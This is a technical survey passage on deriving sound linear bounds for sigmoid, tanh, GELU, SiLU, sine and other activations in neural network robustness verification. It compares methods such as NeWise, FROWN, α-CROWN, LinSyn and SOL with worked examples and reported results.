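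The loss can be larger. On one six-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues measured an average radius of 0.0302 with VeriNet's rule and 0.0360 with DeepCert's, although they averaged over only 10 images.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the intervals that VeriNet and DeepCert computed for hidden neurons on two networks, one where VeriNet certified more and one where DeepCert did. On each network, the tool that certified more had mostly narrower intervals, and its advantage grew from layer to layer. This finding led them to the NeWise rule.

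On the same 20 networks, NeWise beat DeepCert and VeriNet on all 11 convolutional ones, mostly by 1 to 6 percent and once by 35 percent. It lost on all 9 fully connected ones, by 5 to 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because they reuse weights across the image. That explanation is doubtful in general, because Xiao and colleagues also tested convolutional networks and found a rule that certified larger radii than NeWise in 94 percent of their cases.

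The Ti-Lin rule uses only one value from the network, the input $m$ that the neuron receives when the network's input is unperturbed. If $m \ge 0$, the upper line is the tangent at $m$ if that is sound, and otherwise the chord or the tangent through the left endpoint, whichever applies. The lower line is the chord if that is sound, and otherwise the tangent through the right endpoint. For negative $m$ the roles are mirrored. Computing $m$ takes one ordinary run of the network. The gains over VeriNet and DeepCert were consistent but usually tiny, and for tanh and arctan networks on colour photographs the three rules mostly gave the same results to three significant digits.

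### When no weight is negative

There is one class of networks for which a neuron-wise rule is provably the best. Zhang and colleagues prove that the NeWise lines are network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- in the first layer, all the weights leaving a given input have the same sign;
- in every later layer, no weight is negative.

Under these conditions, changing any one input moves all neurons in the same direction, so a single corner of the input box minimizes every neuron at once. At that corner, each neuron is at the lower end $l$ of its interval, where the NeWise lower line equals $f(l)$, so no layer adds error and the final bound is the exact minimum. The opposite corner similarly gives the exact maximum.

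The argument fails when a later layer subtracts one neuron from another. The output is lowest when one neuron is low and the other is high, but if both depend on the same inputs, there may be no corner where both happen. In the example above, the corner that puts $z_1$ at its lower end leaves $z_2$ in the middle, where the flat upper line is 0.171 too high. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's three negative weights with positive ones, their optimizer returned exactly the NeWise lines.

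The theorem has limited use because running the network on two opposite corners already gives the exact range of each score, without linear bounds, if one corner minimizes every neuron and the other maximizes every neuron. The theorem also applies only to individual scores, not to the difference between two scores, because taking the difference reintroduces a negative weight.

NeWise certified larger average radii than its three competitors on all 22 non-negative sigmoid networks in the main comparison, with gains of 2.5 to 96 percent. The largest gain was on a network for clothing images with layers of 100 neurons, where the average radius was 0.0312, against 0.0194 for VeriNet, 0.0188 for DeepCert and 0.0159 for RobustVerifier. The paper's headline improvement of 251 percent is for a tanh network and measures the standard deviation of the radius across images, not its average. The networks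 were about 90 percent accurate on handwritten digits, 85 percent on clothing and 40 percent on colour photographs.

### Why the best lines are hard to find

With one hidden layer, finding the network-wise tightest lines is a convex optimization problem. The input intervals depend only on the first layer's weights, so they stay fixed. For any fixed input $x$, the lower bound is linear in the slopes and constants of the lines. The verifier takes the minimum over all $x$, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The soundness conditions are also linear in the slopes and constants, so they define a convex set. A concave function on a convex set has no local maximum below the global one, so an optimizer that climbs steadily reaches the best lines.

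With two hidden layers, the coefficient of an input contains products of slopes such as $a_1 a_2$, where $a_1$ is the slope of a line in the first layer and $a_2$ of one in the second. Such a product is neither concave nor convex. Halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0) it is 0.25, above the value of 0 at both ends, and halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.25, below the endpoint average of 0.5. The lines in the first layer also determine the input intervals in the second, and therefore which lines are sound there. Changing a later slope can reverse the sign of a coefficient, so that the bound must use an earlier neuron's upper line instead of its lower one.

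Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fastened CROWN* that the problem is in general non-convex beyond one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues state that no efficient algorithm is known for finding the exact optimum. In practice, verifiers use good lines rather than the best ones. This is safe because every candidate is sound, so a poor search only reduces precision.

### Gradient descent on the tangent points

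An optimizable relaxation is a family of sound bounds with a free parameter that gradient descent can tune. For S-shaped functions, the natural parameter is the tangent point. Lyu and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, with the slopes fixed, raising a lower line's constant or reducing an upper line's constant never loosens the output bound. Each line should therefore touch the curve, leaving only its slope to choose.

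They also prove that replacing a neuron's line with one that is closer to the curve at every point in the interval cannot worsen the output bound, provided the verifier uses the same lines for that neuron every time. The steep and flat lines on [−2, 2] cross, so neither is closer everywhere and the theorem does not rank them.

The FROWN method keeps the chord wherever it is sound. Elsewhere it uses a tangent and adjusts the tangent point within the range where the line is sound. In each round, it computes the output bound and its gradient with respect to all tangent points, then moves the points in the direction that tightens the bound. If a point leaves its range, the method moves it back to the nearest end.

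The two-neuron network shows the procedure at work. Let $d_1$ be the tangent point of the lower line for $z_1$, with range [−2, −0.917], and $d_2$ that of the upper line for $z_2$, with range [0.917, 2]. The lower bound on $D$ is seven times the first line's height at −2 minus the second line's height at 0, and its derivatives are

$$7\,\sigma''(d_1)\,(-2 - d_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma''(d_2)\,d_2.$$

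Both are negative inside the ranges, so both points move left. With a step size of 1 and starting points of ∓1.5, the search runs as follows.

| Step | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Lower bound on $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.500 | 1.500 | 0.161 |
| 1 | −1.832 | 1.358 | 0.252 |
| 2 | −1.933 | 1.227 | 0.275 |
| 3 | −1.972 | 1.110 | 0.289 |
| 4 | −1.988 | 1.005 | 0.299 |
| 5 | −1.995 | 0.917 | 0.307 |

The fifth step would have moved $d_2$ to 0.914, past its limit, so the procedure sets it back to that limit. The remaining gap of 0.027 to the true minimum comes from the relaxation itself, and no other choice of single lines can close it.

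When FROWN bounds a hidden neuron, it chooses new lines in all earlier layers for that neuron alone, because different neurons benefit from different lines. This tightens the intermediate intervals as well as the final bound, but it multiplies the number of optimizations. Lyu and colleagues report these average certified radii for sigmoid networks.

| Data and network (layers × neurons) | CROWN | FROWN | Gain | Seconds per image or sample |
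|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor diagnosis, 4 × 20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 39% | 0.7 |
| Motor diagnosis, 12 × 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 93% | 8.7 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 × 20 | 0.0153 | 0.0174 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 20 × 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 27% | 45 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 × 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 19% | 13 |
| Colour photographs, 4 × 2,048 | 0.0069 | 0.0082 | 18% | not given |
| Colour photographs, 8 × 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 38% | not given |

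The gain tends to grow with depth. On ReLU networks of the same size for colour photographs, it was much smaller, 4 percent at four layers and 9 percent at eight. Some of the sigmoid gain may come from sound chords rather than optimization, since FROWN uses them on intervals that cross zero and CROWN does not. A linear programming solver with up to three lines per side took 1,319 seconds per image on the 5 × 100 network and certified a smaller radius (0.0177).

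α-CROWN applies the same idea to ReLU by tuning the slope of the lower line $\alpha x$ between 0 and 1, and its successor α,β-CROWN also tunes sigmoid and tanh lines. Shi and colleagues measured what this buys on eight networks for handwritten digits, with 100 images each. On the four sigmoid networks, the number of verified cases rose from 230 out of 400 with fixed lines to 289 with optimized ones. On the four tanh networks it rose from 141 to 264, and on one of them from 18 out of 100 to 65.

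Chevalier and colleagues make the slope the free parameter in their method, α-sig. Once the slope is fixed, the closed formula for the tangent point gives the rest of the line. The method calculates the slope limits once, beforehand, so it doesn't need to search for a new tangent in each round. Before each gradient step, it works backwards through the network and records the sign of every coefficient, which determines whether a neuron currently needs its upper or its lower line.

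Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on randomly generated four-layer networks, with 300 gradient steps for each method. In the trial with large weights, α-sig gave bounds that were 0.1 to 1.3 percent better on all networks with 50 or more neurons per layer. It took 0.17 seconds at 50 neurons per layer and 10 seconds at 1,000, compared with 38 and 83 seconds for α-CROWN. In a second trial with progressively smaller weights, its bounds were up to 32 percent worse on the smallest networks. The researchers attribute this to α-sig's input intervals, which came from plain interval arithmetic and were looser than the ones α-CROWN computed.

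### Two numbers for the whole network

Gradient descent adjusts thousands of tangent points separately, whereas König and colleagues adjust two numbers that all neurons share, a starting point $s$ and a multiplier $\psi$. For an upper line, the procedure first tries the tangent at $s$ on each neuron. If the tangent is unsound, it multiplies the point by $\psi$ and tries again until the tangent is sound. Neurons can therefore get different lines from the same two numbers. With $s = 0.5$ and $\psi = 1.5$, a neuron with the interval [−1, 1] keeps the point 0.5, where the tangent is already sound. For a neuron with the interval [−2, 2], the tangents at 0.5 and 0.75 are unsound, so the procedure stops at 1.125.

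König and colleagues choose the numbers with SMAC, a general tool for tuning algorithm settings. SMAC tries a pair of values, records the resulting lower bound on the margin, fits a statistical model to all results so far and uses the model to pick the next pair. The search starts over for each image and stops after 150 trials, each requiring a complete bound computation.

The test covered four networks, each at four perturbation sizes. The reported average improvement in the lower bound is 25 percent, calculated relative to the new bound. Relative to the old bound, the average is about 15 percent, and the largest reported gain, from −15.6 to −5.5, is 65 percent instead of 184 percent. Most of the bounds remained negative, so the number of certified cases rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600.

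The comparison is still informative because the baseline for the sigmoid networks already included gradient optimization. A search over two numbers improved on it in 10 of 12 settings, so gradient descent had evidently not found the best lines in those settings.

On the sigmoid network for handwritten digits, the baseline did worse at a smaller perturbation. It certified 3 images at 0.3, with an average bound of −5.2, and none at 0.12, with an average bound of −9.5. Every bound proved for the larger set of inputs also holds for the smaller set inside it, so unless the figures are misprinted, better lines were available at 0.12 and the baseline did not find them. This problem can also affect the binary search for a certified radius, which assumes that a verifier that succeeds at one radius will succeed at every smaller one.

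### A rule of use

A verifier should use the chord wherever it is sound. On mixed intervals in a fully connected network with weights of both signs, it should start with VeriNet's least-area lines. For convolutional networks the evidence is divided, so the verifier should compute the bounds twice, once with the least-area lines and once with the NeWise lines, and keep the better result. This is always sound, and the verifier can do the same for every hidden neuron by intersecting the two intervals before it moves on to the next layer. If the later weights are all non-negative, it should evaluate the two extreme corners instead.

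The lines don't need optimizing if the starting lines already prove the property. If they don't, the next step is to look for a counterexample with an attack (a search for an input that the network misclassifies), because no choice of lines can prove a false property. Optimizing the lines in the remaining cases is most likely to help on deep networks, on tanh, and when the bound is only slightly negative. König and colleagues certified two additional images in a setting where the average bound improved by only 1 percent. At very small perturbations, the lines already fit well, and tuning them adds little.

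α-sig stops when the bound changes by less than a set tolerance from one step to the next. If the bound is still negative at that point, the search has stalled and should be restarted from a different pair of lines, such as the flat pair if it began with the steep one. The lines found for a slightly larger perturbation are also worth trying. If a restart ends at a clearly better value, the earlier run was stuck at a local optimum and further restarts are worthwhile. If all runs end at about the same value, with many tangent points at the limits of their ranges, the lines are probably close to the best available and more gradient steps will not help.

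The remaining options are then to tighten or split the input intervals. Shi and colleagues tested six sigmoid and tanh networks on colour photographs, using only cases that fixed lines had failed to prove. They proved 157 of the 600 cases by optimizing the lines and another 98 by splitting.

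## Bounding GELU, SiLU and other non-monotone activations

GELU and SiLU dip below zero before they rise, so they are not monotone, and each has two inflection points instead of one. Both multiply the input by a gate that increases from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The names stand for Gaussian error linear unit and sigmoid linear unit, and many papers call SiLU "Swish". Kern and colleagues list GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers among the models that use GELU, and the language model LLaMA and the object detector YOLOv7 among those that use Swish or a variant of it.

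### One minimum and two inflection points

Write $\varphi$ for the normal density, the derivative of $\Phi$. Differentiating twice gives

$$\mathrm{GELU}''(x) = (2 - x^2)\,\varphi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}''(x) = \bigl(2 - x\tanh(x/2)\bigr)\,\sigma'(x).$$

Since $\varphi$ and $\sigma'$ are positive, each second derivative has the same sign as the factor in front. Both functions are concave on the far left, convex in the middle and concave again on the far right.

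| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at | −0.752 | −1.278 |
| Value there | −0.170 | −0.278 |
| Inflection points | ±√2 ≈ ±1.414 | ±2.399 |
| Smallest and largest slope | −0.129 and 1.129 | −0.100 and 1.100 |

GELU's slope is just below 0 for very negative inputs, falls to −0.129 at −√2, rises to 1.129 at √2, and then falls back towards 1. It crosses zero only once, so GELU has only one minimum.

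For a sigmoid, the values at $l$ and $u$ are the output range. For GELU on [−3, 1] they are −0.004 and 0.841, but the function drops to −0.170 in between. A verifier that trusted the endpoints would pass an unsound interval to the next layer. The correct range runs from the minimum value, if the minimum lies inside the interval, up to the larger of the two endpoint values. (A function that falls and then rises always has its maximum at an end.)

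Some rules for S-shaped functions also fail, including DeepPoly's, which relies on the slope being smallest at an endpoint. For GELU on [−3, 1], it would draw a lower line through the left endpoint with slope −0.012. At GELU's minimum, that line would be at −0.03, far above the curve.

### The cases

The chord-and-tangent proofs for S-shaped functions rely only on curvature, not monotonicity, so they also work on any interval that contains exactly one inflection point. If the concave part comes first, left and right swap roles. The inflection points are ±√2 for GELU and about ±2.399 for SiLU.

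| Position of the interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely left of −√2 or entirely right of √2 | any tangent | chord |
| Entirely between −√2 and √2 | chord | any tangent |
| $l < -\sqrt2 < u \le \sqrt2$ | chord if $f'(l) \le k$; otherwise a tangent in the concave part, at the limit through the right end | chord if $f'(u) \le k$; otherwise a tangent in the convex part, at the limit through the left end |
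| $-\sqrt2 \le l < \sqrt2 < u$ | chord if $f'(u) \ge k$; otherwise a tangent in the concave part, at the limit through the left end | chord if $f'(l) \ge k$; otherwise a tangent in the convex part, at the limit through the right end |
| $l < -\sqrt2$ and $u > \sqrt2$ | chord | a tangent in the convex part, between the one through the left end and the one through the right end |

"At the limit" means that the tangent point can lie anywhere from the interval's endpoint in that part of the curve to the point whose tangent passes through the opposite endpoint.

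On [−3, −0.5], for example, the chord has slope −0.060. The curve's slope is −0.012 at the left end and 0.133 at the right, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The upper line can be the tangent at any point from −3 to about −2.114, where the tangent passes through the curve's right endpoint. The lower line can be the tangent at any point from about −0.976, where the tangent passes through the left endpoint, to −0.5.

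The table becomes much shorter for intervals that cross zero, because the chord is always a sound upper line. GELU and SiLU both have the form $f(x) = x\,g(x)$, where the gate $g$ is increasing. For $x$ between 0 and $u$, $g(x) \le g(u)$, so $f(x) \le g(u)\,x$. For $x$ between $l$ and 0, $g(x) \ge g(l)$, and multiplying by the negative $x$ gives $f(x) \le g(l)\,x$. The curve therefore lies on or below the two segments that join the origin to its endpoints. Since $g(l) < g(u)$, the slope increases at the origin, so the chord lies above both segments. This argument needs no second derivative, and it also covers Mish, $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$, because its gate is increasing.

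GELU and SiLU both have the symmetry $f(x) - f(-x) = x$, so if $ax + b$ is an upper or lower line on $[l, u]$, then $(1-a)x + b$ is a line of the same type on $[-u, -l]$. An implementation can therefore derive the cases on one side of zero and reflect them.

### GELU on [−3, 1]

The interval crosses zero, so the upper line is the chord. Its slope is (0.8413 + 0.0040)/4 = 0.2113. Rounding the coefficients so that the bound still holds gives the line $0.2114x + 0.6302$.

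The lower line must be a tangent in the convex part. The right end lies in that part itself and sets no limit, but the left end does. The tangent at $d$ is low enough at −3 if

$$f(d) + f'(d)(-3 - d) \;\le\; f(-3) = -0.00405.$$

In the convex part, moving $d$ to the right lowers the line at −3, so bisection works as before and gives $d \approx -0.976$. Even rounding $d$ to −0.98 would make the line unsound, because that tangent equals −0.0020 at −3, which is above the curve. The safe line is $-0.0773x - 0.2361$.

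Every tangent point from there to 1 is sound, and the choice matters.

| Tangent point | Lower line | Lowest value on [−3, 1] | Area below the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.976 | $-0.077x - 0.236$ | −0.313 | 2.31 |
| −0.752 | $-0.170$ | −0.170 | 2.35 |
| 0 | $0.5x$ | −1.5 | 3.67 |
| 1 | $1.083x - 0.242$ | −3.49 | 6.98 |

The tangent through the left end has the least area, because the midpoint −1 lies just outside the sound range and −0.976 is the nearest point inside it. The horizontal tangent at the minimum has only 2 percent more area and reproduces the lower end of the true range exactly, whereas on the sigmoid, the lines that preserved the range enclosed six times the area of the tightest pair. The steeper lines at the bottom of the table look poor on this neuron, but like a slope of 1 for ReLU, they can give the better output bound when the worst-case input puts the neuron near its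 upper end.

### Tuning the tangent point

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound verifier of Shi and colleagues, makes this tangent point the free parameter. Its hand-derived relaxation for GELU treats intervals on one side of zero like those of an S-shaped function. When the interval crosses zero, the upper bound is the chord and the lower bound is a tangent. Binary search finds the two points whose tangents pass through the curve's left and right endpoints, and gradient descent can then move the lower tangent point anywhere between them. If an endpoint lies in the convex part of the curve, the tangent point can move as far as that endpoint.

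*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) refines the case distinction with separate parameters for the lower tangent, the upper tangent on the left and the upper tangent on the right. Its bounds are significantly tighter than GenBaB's before gradient descent begins. Kern and colleagues likewise found better starting lines for GELU than α-CROWN's built-in ones. On intervals that cross zero, only the starting lines can be improved, because the chord is the lowest possible upper line and GenBaB's range of tangents already contains every lower line for which no other is tighter throughout the interval.

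### Sine

Researchers have proposed networks with sine activations for representing and rendering images and scenes. For sine, a table like the one for GELU would be infinitely long, because sine has an inflection point at every multiple of $\pi$. A lower line also has to stay below every trough in the interval, and there may be several.

GenBaB first tests the chord and keeps it if it is sound. If not, and the function is monotone on the interval with at most one inflection point, it uses the S-shaped method. The remaining intervals contain several turning points, and for these Shi and colleagues use the fact that a sloping lower bound only has to stay below one trough. A falling line that touches the first trough is even lower at the later ones, and a rising line only has to touch the last trough.

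To find the falling line, the method moves the left end into a standard period by subtracting $2\pi k$, with

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{l + \pi/2}{2\pi} \right\rfloor,$$

so that the shifted end lies between $-\pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$. Binary search then finds the point near the trough at $3\pi/2$ whose tangent passes through the shifted end, and adding $2\pi k$ moves it back. The right end gets the same treatment with the last trough.

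On [0, 15] the function has troughs at 4.712 and 10.996. The steepest falling lower line touches it at 4.493 and has slope −0.217, and the steepest rising one touches it at 11.447 and has slope 0.436. As the parameter varies between these extremes, the line passes through the horizontal position at −1, where it touches both troughs. The tangent point jumps from one trough to the other there, but the line itself changes continuously. A single parameter therefore describes the whole family, however many periods the interval contains. The upper line works the same way with peaks.

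For a fixed slope $m$, Kern and colleagues similarly reduce the number of points to check. From one period to the next, $\sin x - mx$ changes by $-2\pi m$, so its peaks rise or fall steadily. Only the first or last peak in the interval, or one of the interval's ends, can determine the constant term of the upper line.

### What decomposition costs

A verifier without a rule for SiLU can treat it as the product of $x$ and $\sigma(x)$, bound each factor, and multiply the intervals. On [−2, 2], $\sigma(x)$ lies in [0.119, 0.881], so the product is [−1.762, 1.762], while the true range is [−0.278, 1.762]. The lower bound is too loose because it combines $x = -2$ with $\sigma(x) = 0.881$, but $\sigma(-2)$ is only 0.119. The error grows with the width of the interval. On [−10, 10], the lower bound drops to about −10, while SiLU's minimum is still −0.278.

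Linear bounds on the product, which a later section derives, recover part of the loss. On [−2, 2], the pair with the least area between them is $0.5x + 0.762$ and $0.5x - 0.762$. The upper line is the chord of SiLU, so decomposition loses nothing there. However, the tangent to SiLU at zero, $0.5x$, is a tighter sound lower line, so decomposition doubles the area between the lines.

Decomposing an activation also slows the computation of bounds. Mish breaks down into an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product, and each step makes the network deeper for back-substitution. Kern and colleagues attribute α-CROWN's slow initial bounds on one Mish network to this added depth. Those bounds took 451 seconds for 100 images, compared with 14 seconds for the GELU version.

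### Splitting into two monotone functions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, write a non-monotone activation as a difference of two functions instead of a product. Their verifier encloses each activation between two staircases, and for a function that never decreases it can read the height of each step off the step's ends. To extend this to GELU and SiLU, they collect the rises and the falls separately:

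$$f_+(x) = f(0) + \int_0^x \max(f'(t), 0)\,dt, \qquad f_-(x) = \int_0^x \max(-f'(t), 0)\,dt.$$

Both $f_+$ and $f_-$ are non-decreasing, and $f = f_+ - f_-$. For GELU, which has its minimum at $m$, the two functions are $f_+(x) = f(\max(x, m))$ and $f_-(x) = f(m) - f(\min(x, m))$. The next layer applies its weights $W$ to $f_+$ and $-W$ to $f_-$, so the network's output is unchanged.

The split doubles the number of activation variables in every such layer. Li and colleagues also warn that separate intervals for the two parts may give looser bounds. On [−3, 1], $f_+$ lies in [−0.170, 0.841] and $f_-$ in [−0.166, 0], and subtracting the intervals gives [−0.170, 1.007]. The upper end is 0.166 too high because it combines $f_+$ at $x = 1$ with $f_-$ at $x = -3$.

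With linear bounds, the loss in this example almost disappears. The lines obtained by splitting GELU enclose an area of 2.33, compared with 2.31 for the direct ones. Each part has a single inflection point, $f_+$ at √2 and $f_-$ at −√2, and is convex before it and concave after it, so the method for S-shaped functions works for both without a new table. Splitting is therefore an easy way to add GELU to a tool that already supports sigmoid, provided that the tool can handle the extra variables.

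### Derivatives of activations

Some properties concern the network's gradient. A control barrier function certifies that a controlled system, such as a robot, can remain in a safe region. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to each state $x$, negative for every unsafe state, and wherever $B(x) \ge 0$ some permitted control must achieve

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot \dot{x} + \alpha(B(x)) \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the system's velocity under that control and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. When $B$ is a neural network, the chain rule turns its gradient into a product of one matrix per layer, each containing the weights multiplied by the activation's derivative. The verifier therefore needs lines around $\sigma'$ as well as $\sigma$, and then bounds on the products.

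The derivatives of sigmoid and tanh are bell-shaped. The sigmoid's derivative peaks at 0.25 and has inflection points at ±1.317. It is concave between these points and convex outside them, the reverse of GELU, so the GELU table applies with the upper and lower lines swapped and the slope inequalities reversed. The GELU shortcut for intervals that cross zero does not work for these derivatives. On [−3, 1], the chord of tanh's derivative has slope 0.103, but the curve's slope at −3 is only 0.020, so the curve falls below the chord immediately to the right of −3.

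*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* gives both lines the slope of the chord and shifts them until they enclose the curve. For the bell-shaped derivative of tanh, the points with slope $m$ satisfy the cubic $2t^3 - 2t = m$, where $t = \tanh x$, so only these few points and the interval's endpoints need checking. The paper's formula for the derivative of the sigmoid omits the endpoints on intervals that cross an inflection point. On [−2, 2] this leaves only the peak at zero, which would give a constant lower bound of 0.25, above the rest of the bell. The formula for tanh takes the minimum over the whole interval and is correct, and all of the paper's experiments use tanh.

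*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also relaxes the bell-shaped derivatives of tanh and sigmoid directly, although it notes that a verifier could instead compose relaxations of tanh, sigmoid, squares and products. Composing them can be very loose for the sigmoid's derivative, $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$. On [−1, 1], both $\sigma$ and $1 - \sigma$ lie in [0.269, 0.731], so multiplying their intervals gives [0.072, 0.534], almost nine times as wide as the true range [0.197, 0.250].

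Even direct linear bounds are loose for a bell-shaped function on a wide interval. On [−3, 3] the chord of tanh's derivative is horizontal, so the parallel lower and upper bounds are the constants 0.01 and 1. The barrier-function verifier therefore splits the state space into small regions. On two benchmarks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it proved the property in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, using 1,432 and 3,554 regions. The solver dReal, which reasons about the exact nonlinear functions, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks. On the hardest benchmark, with a network of the same size, the verifier needed about three million regions and 36 minutes.

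GELU's derivative is even harder to bound. Its own second derivative is $x(x^2 - 4)\,\varphi(x)$, so it has inflection points at −2, 0 and 2, as well as a minimum at −√2 and a maximum at √2. An interval can then contain up to four stretches of alternating curvature, compared with three for GELU itself.

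## Deriving bounds automatically for any activation function

GELU needs a table of five cases, and an activation with a different pattern of curvature needs a new table. Researchers keep proposing such functions. Three further examples are

$$\mathrm{LiSHT}(x) = x\tanh x, \quad \mathrm{AtanSq}(x) = \arctan(x)^2 - x, \quad \mathrm{LogLog}(x) = 1 - e^{-e^x}.$$

An automatic method takes only the formula for $f$ and an interval $[l, u]$, and returns sound upper and lower lines close to the curve. Nobody has to work out beforehand where the function bends.

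### Fix the slope, then compute the offset

Choose any slope $m$. The line $mx + b$ lies on or above $f$ exactly when $b \ge f(x) - mx$ at every point of the interval. The smallest sound offset for an upper line is therefore

$$b(m) = \max_{x \in [l, u]} \bigl(f(x) - mx\bigr),$$

and the largest sound offset for a lower line is the minimum of the same expression. The identity holds for every continuous function and every slope. It leaves two tasks, choosing a slope and finding a maximum over one variable.

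For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], three slopes give the following upper lines.

| Slope | Touches the curve at | Offset | Height at the midpoint 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 2.06 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| 0.173 | 1.25 | 0.561 | 0.777 |
| 0.204 | 0.91 | 0.527 | 0.782 |

As with VeriNet, an upper line that is lower at the midpoint gives a smaller area, and the second line is the best possible because it touches the curve at the midpoint. For functions in general, the upper hull is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $f$. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) proves that an upper line gives the least area exactly when it meets the upper hull at the midpoint.

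Finding the best slope is easy once $b(m)$ is available. For each fixed $x$, $f(x) - mx$ is linear in $m$, so the maximum over $x$, $b(m)$, is convex. The midpoint height is therefore also convex in $m$, and a downhill search cannot get stuck at a poor slope. Computing the maximum is harder, because evaluating $f(x) - mx$ at a few sample points may give too low an offset, which would make the line unsound.

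### LinSyn: sample, fit, repair, check

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, first find a line that is probably almost sound and then repair it. Their own example is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. A linear program looks for the line $c_1 x + c_2$ that has the least area beneath it and is no lower than the curve at the four samples:

$$\text{minimize } 5.625\,c_1 + 4.5\,c_2 \quad \text{subject to } c_1 s + c_2 \ge \sigma(s) \text{ for each sample } s.$$

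The solution is about $0.2043x + 0.5111$. (The paper prints $0.104x + 0.649$, which is below the sigmoid at the sample point 1.5.) This line meets the sigmoid at 0.25 and 1.5 and lies below it between those points.

A local optimizer, L-BFGS-B, now searches for the largest violation and finds one of 0.016, at $x = 0.914$. LinSyn raises the line by that amount plus a margin of just over a millionth, which gives $0.2043x + 0.5271$. Because a local optimizer can miss the worst point, the solver dReal then has to prove that no violation remains. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and tries again.

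The repaired line is 0.005 higher at the midpoint than the best one. More samples would narrow this gap, but LinSyn gives no guarantee about its size.

LinSyn avoids the losses of decomposition by bounding the function as a whole. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], Paulsen and Wang report that AutoLiRPA, a widely used bounding library, uses decomposition and obtains the upper line $0.825x + 0.96$ and the lower line $-0.15x - 0.495$. The upper line is almost the chord, but the lower one is very loose. The best lower line is about $1.063x - 0.371$, and AutoLiRPA's pair of lines encloses four times the area of the best pair.

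In robustness tests on networks for handwritten digits, LinSyn certified 76 percent of the correctly classified images for Swish and 72 percent for GELU, against 34 and 1 percent for AutoLiRPA's decomposition. LinSyn also works for functions of several inputs, with planes instead of lines. On a recurrent network whose gates used LogLog, it certified 82 percent, against 16 percent for decomposition. With the usual sigmoid and tanh gates, it certified 91 percent, against 93 percent for decomposition. The two factors of products such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ have separate variables, so decomposition loses no connection between them.

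Each line requires a linear program and at least one solver call. Computing each pair of lines takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a network with 2,608 neurons needs thousands of pairs for every image. On the Swish network, LinSyn took 796 seconds and AutoLiRPA took 15.

### A table of rules computed in advance

All neurons with the same activation pose the same kind of problem, differing only in $l$ and $u$. In a second paper, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (2022), Paulsen and Wang therefore move the expensive work to a single computation before any network arrives. They treat each interval as a point $(l, u)$ in the plane, restrict both ends to [−10, 10], and divide the plane into boxes with sides of 0.25. Every box gets one of two templates for its upper line:

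- the chord, raised by a constant $\varepsilon$;
- the tangent at a predicted point $g(l, u)$, raised by a constant $\varepsilon$.

The procedure samples intervals from a box and assigns the chord to the box if it finds no violation for more than half of them. Otherwise, it trains $g$ to predict the tangent point. To get training data, it solves LinSyn's linear program for many sampled intervals, without the proof of soundness, and looks for the point where the curve has the same slope as the resulting line. $g$ is either a linear regression or a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons, whichever has the smaller error. Paulsen and Wang predict the tangent point rather than the slope because it depends almost linearly on $l$ and $u$, and because a tangent touches the curve even if the prediction is poor.

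Neither template is sound yet, so a global optimizer, IbexOpt, computes an upper limit on the violation over all $l$, $u$ and $x$ in the box, which is used as $\varepsilon$. The machine-learned part can therefore make a line loose but not unsound. At run time the verifier rounds $l$ down and $u$ up to multiples of 0.25, looks up the box and evaluates the template.

Building the table took 6.3 hours of processor time for Swish, 13.3 for GELU and 17.7 for LiSHT. Proving soundness took more than 90 percent of that time. With the finished tables, the tool certified 74 percent of the digit images for Swish in 195 seconds and 70 percent for GELU in 289 seconds, almost as many as LinSyn did.

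The weakness is that the worst interval in a box sets $\varepsilon$ for all the others. Kern and colleagues show this for Mish on intervals that start between −9 and −8 and end between −1 and 0. On one of them, the tangent fits well until the shared shift lifts it far off the curve. On another, the shift is small, but the predicted tangent point is a bad choice. The table has no entries outside [−10, 10], so the tool uses a cruder method there.

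### SOL: a proof from the steepness of the function

SOL also computes its bounds at run time, but without a solver. It requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper bound on the steepness of $f$ (1/4 for the sigmoid, 1.129 for GELU). Because $L$ limits how much $f$ can change between two sample points, finitely many evaluations can prove that a line is a sound bound.

The algorithm divides the interval into cells, samples the centre of each, and finds the line that is lowest at the interval's midpoint while staying on or above every sample. Biktairov and Deshmukh find this line by bisection on its midpoint height $h$. Each sample to the left of the midpoint sets a maximum slope for a line with height $h$ at the midpoint, and each sample to the right sets a minimum. If some slope meets all the limits, $h$ is achievable and the search tries a lower value. With the four sigmoid samples from LinSyn's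 example, the limits meet at $h = 0.7665$ and leave only the slope 0.2043, which gives the same line that the linear program found. In Biktairov and Deshmukh's timing tests, this procedure was clearly faster than two general-purpose solvers.

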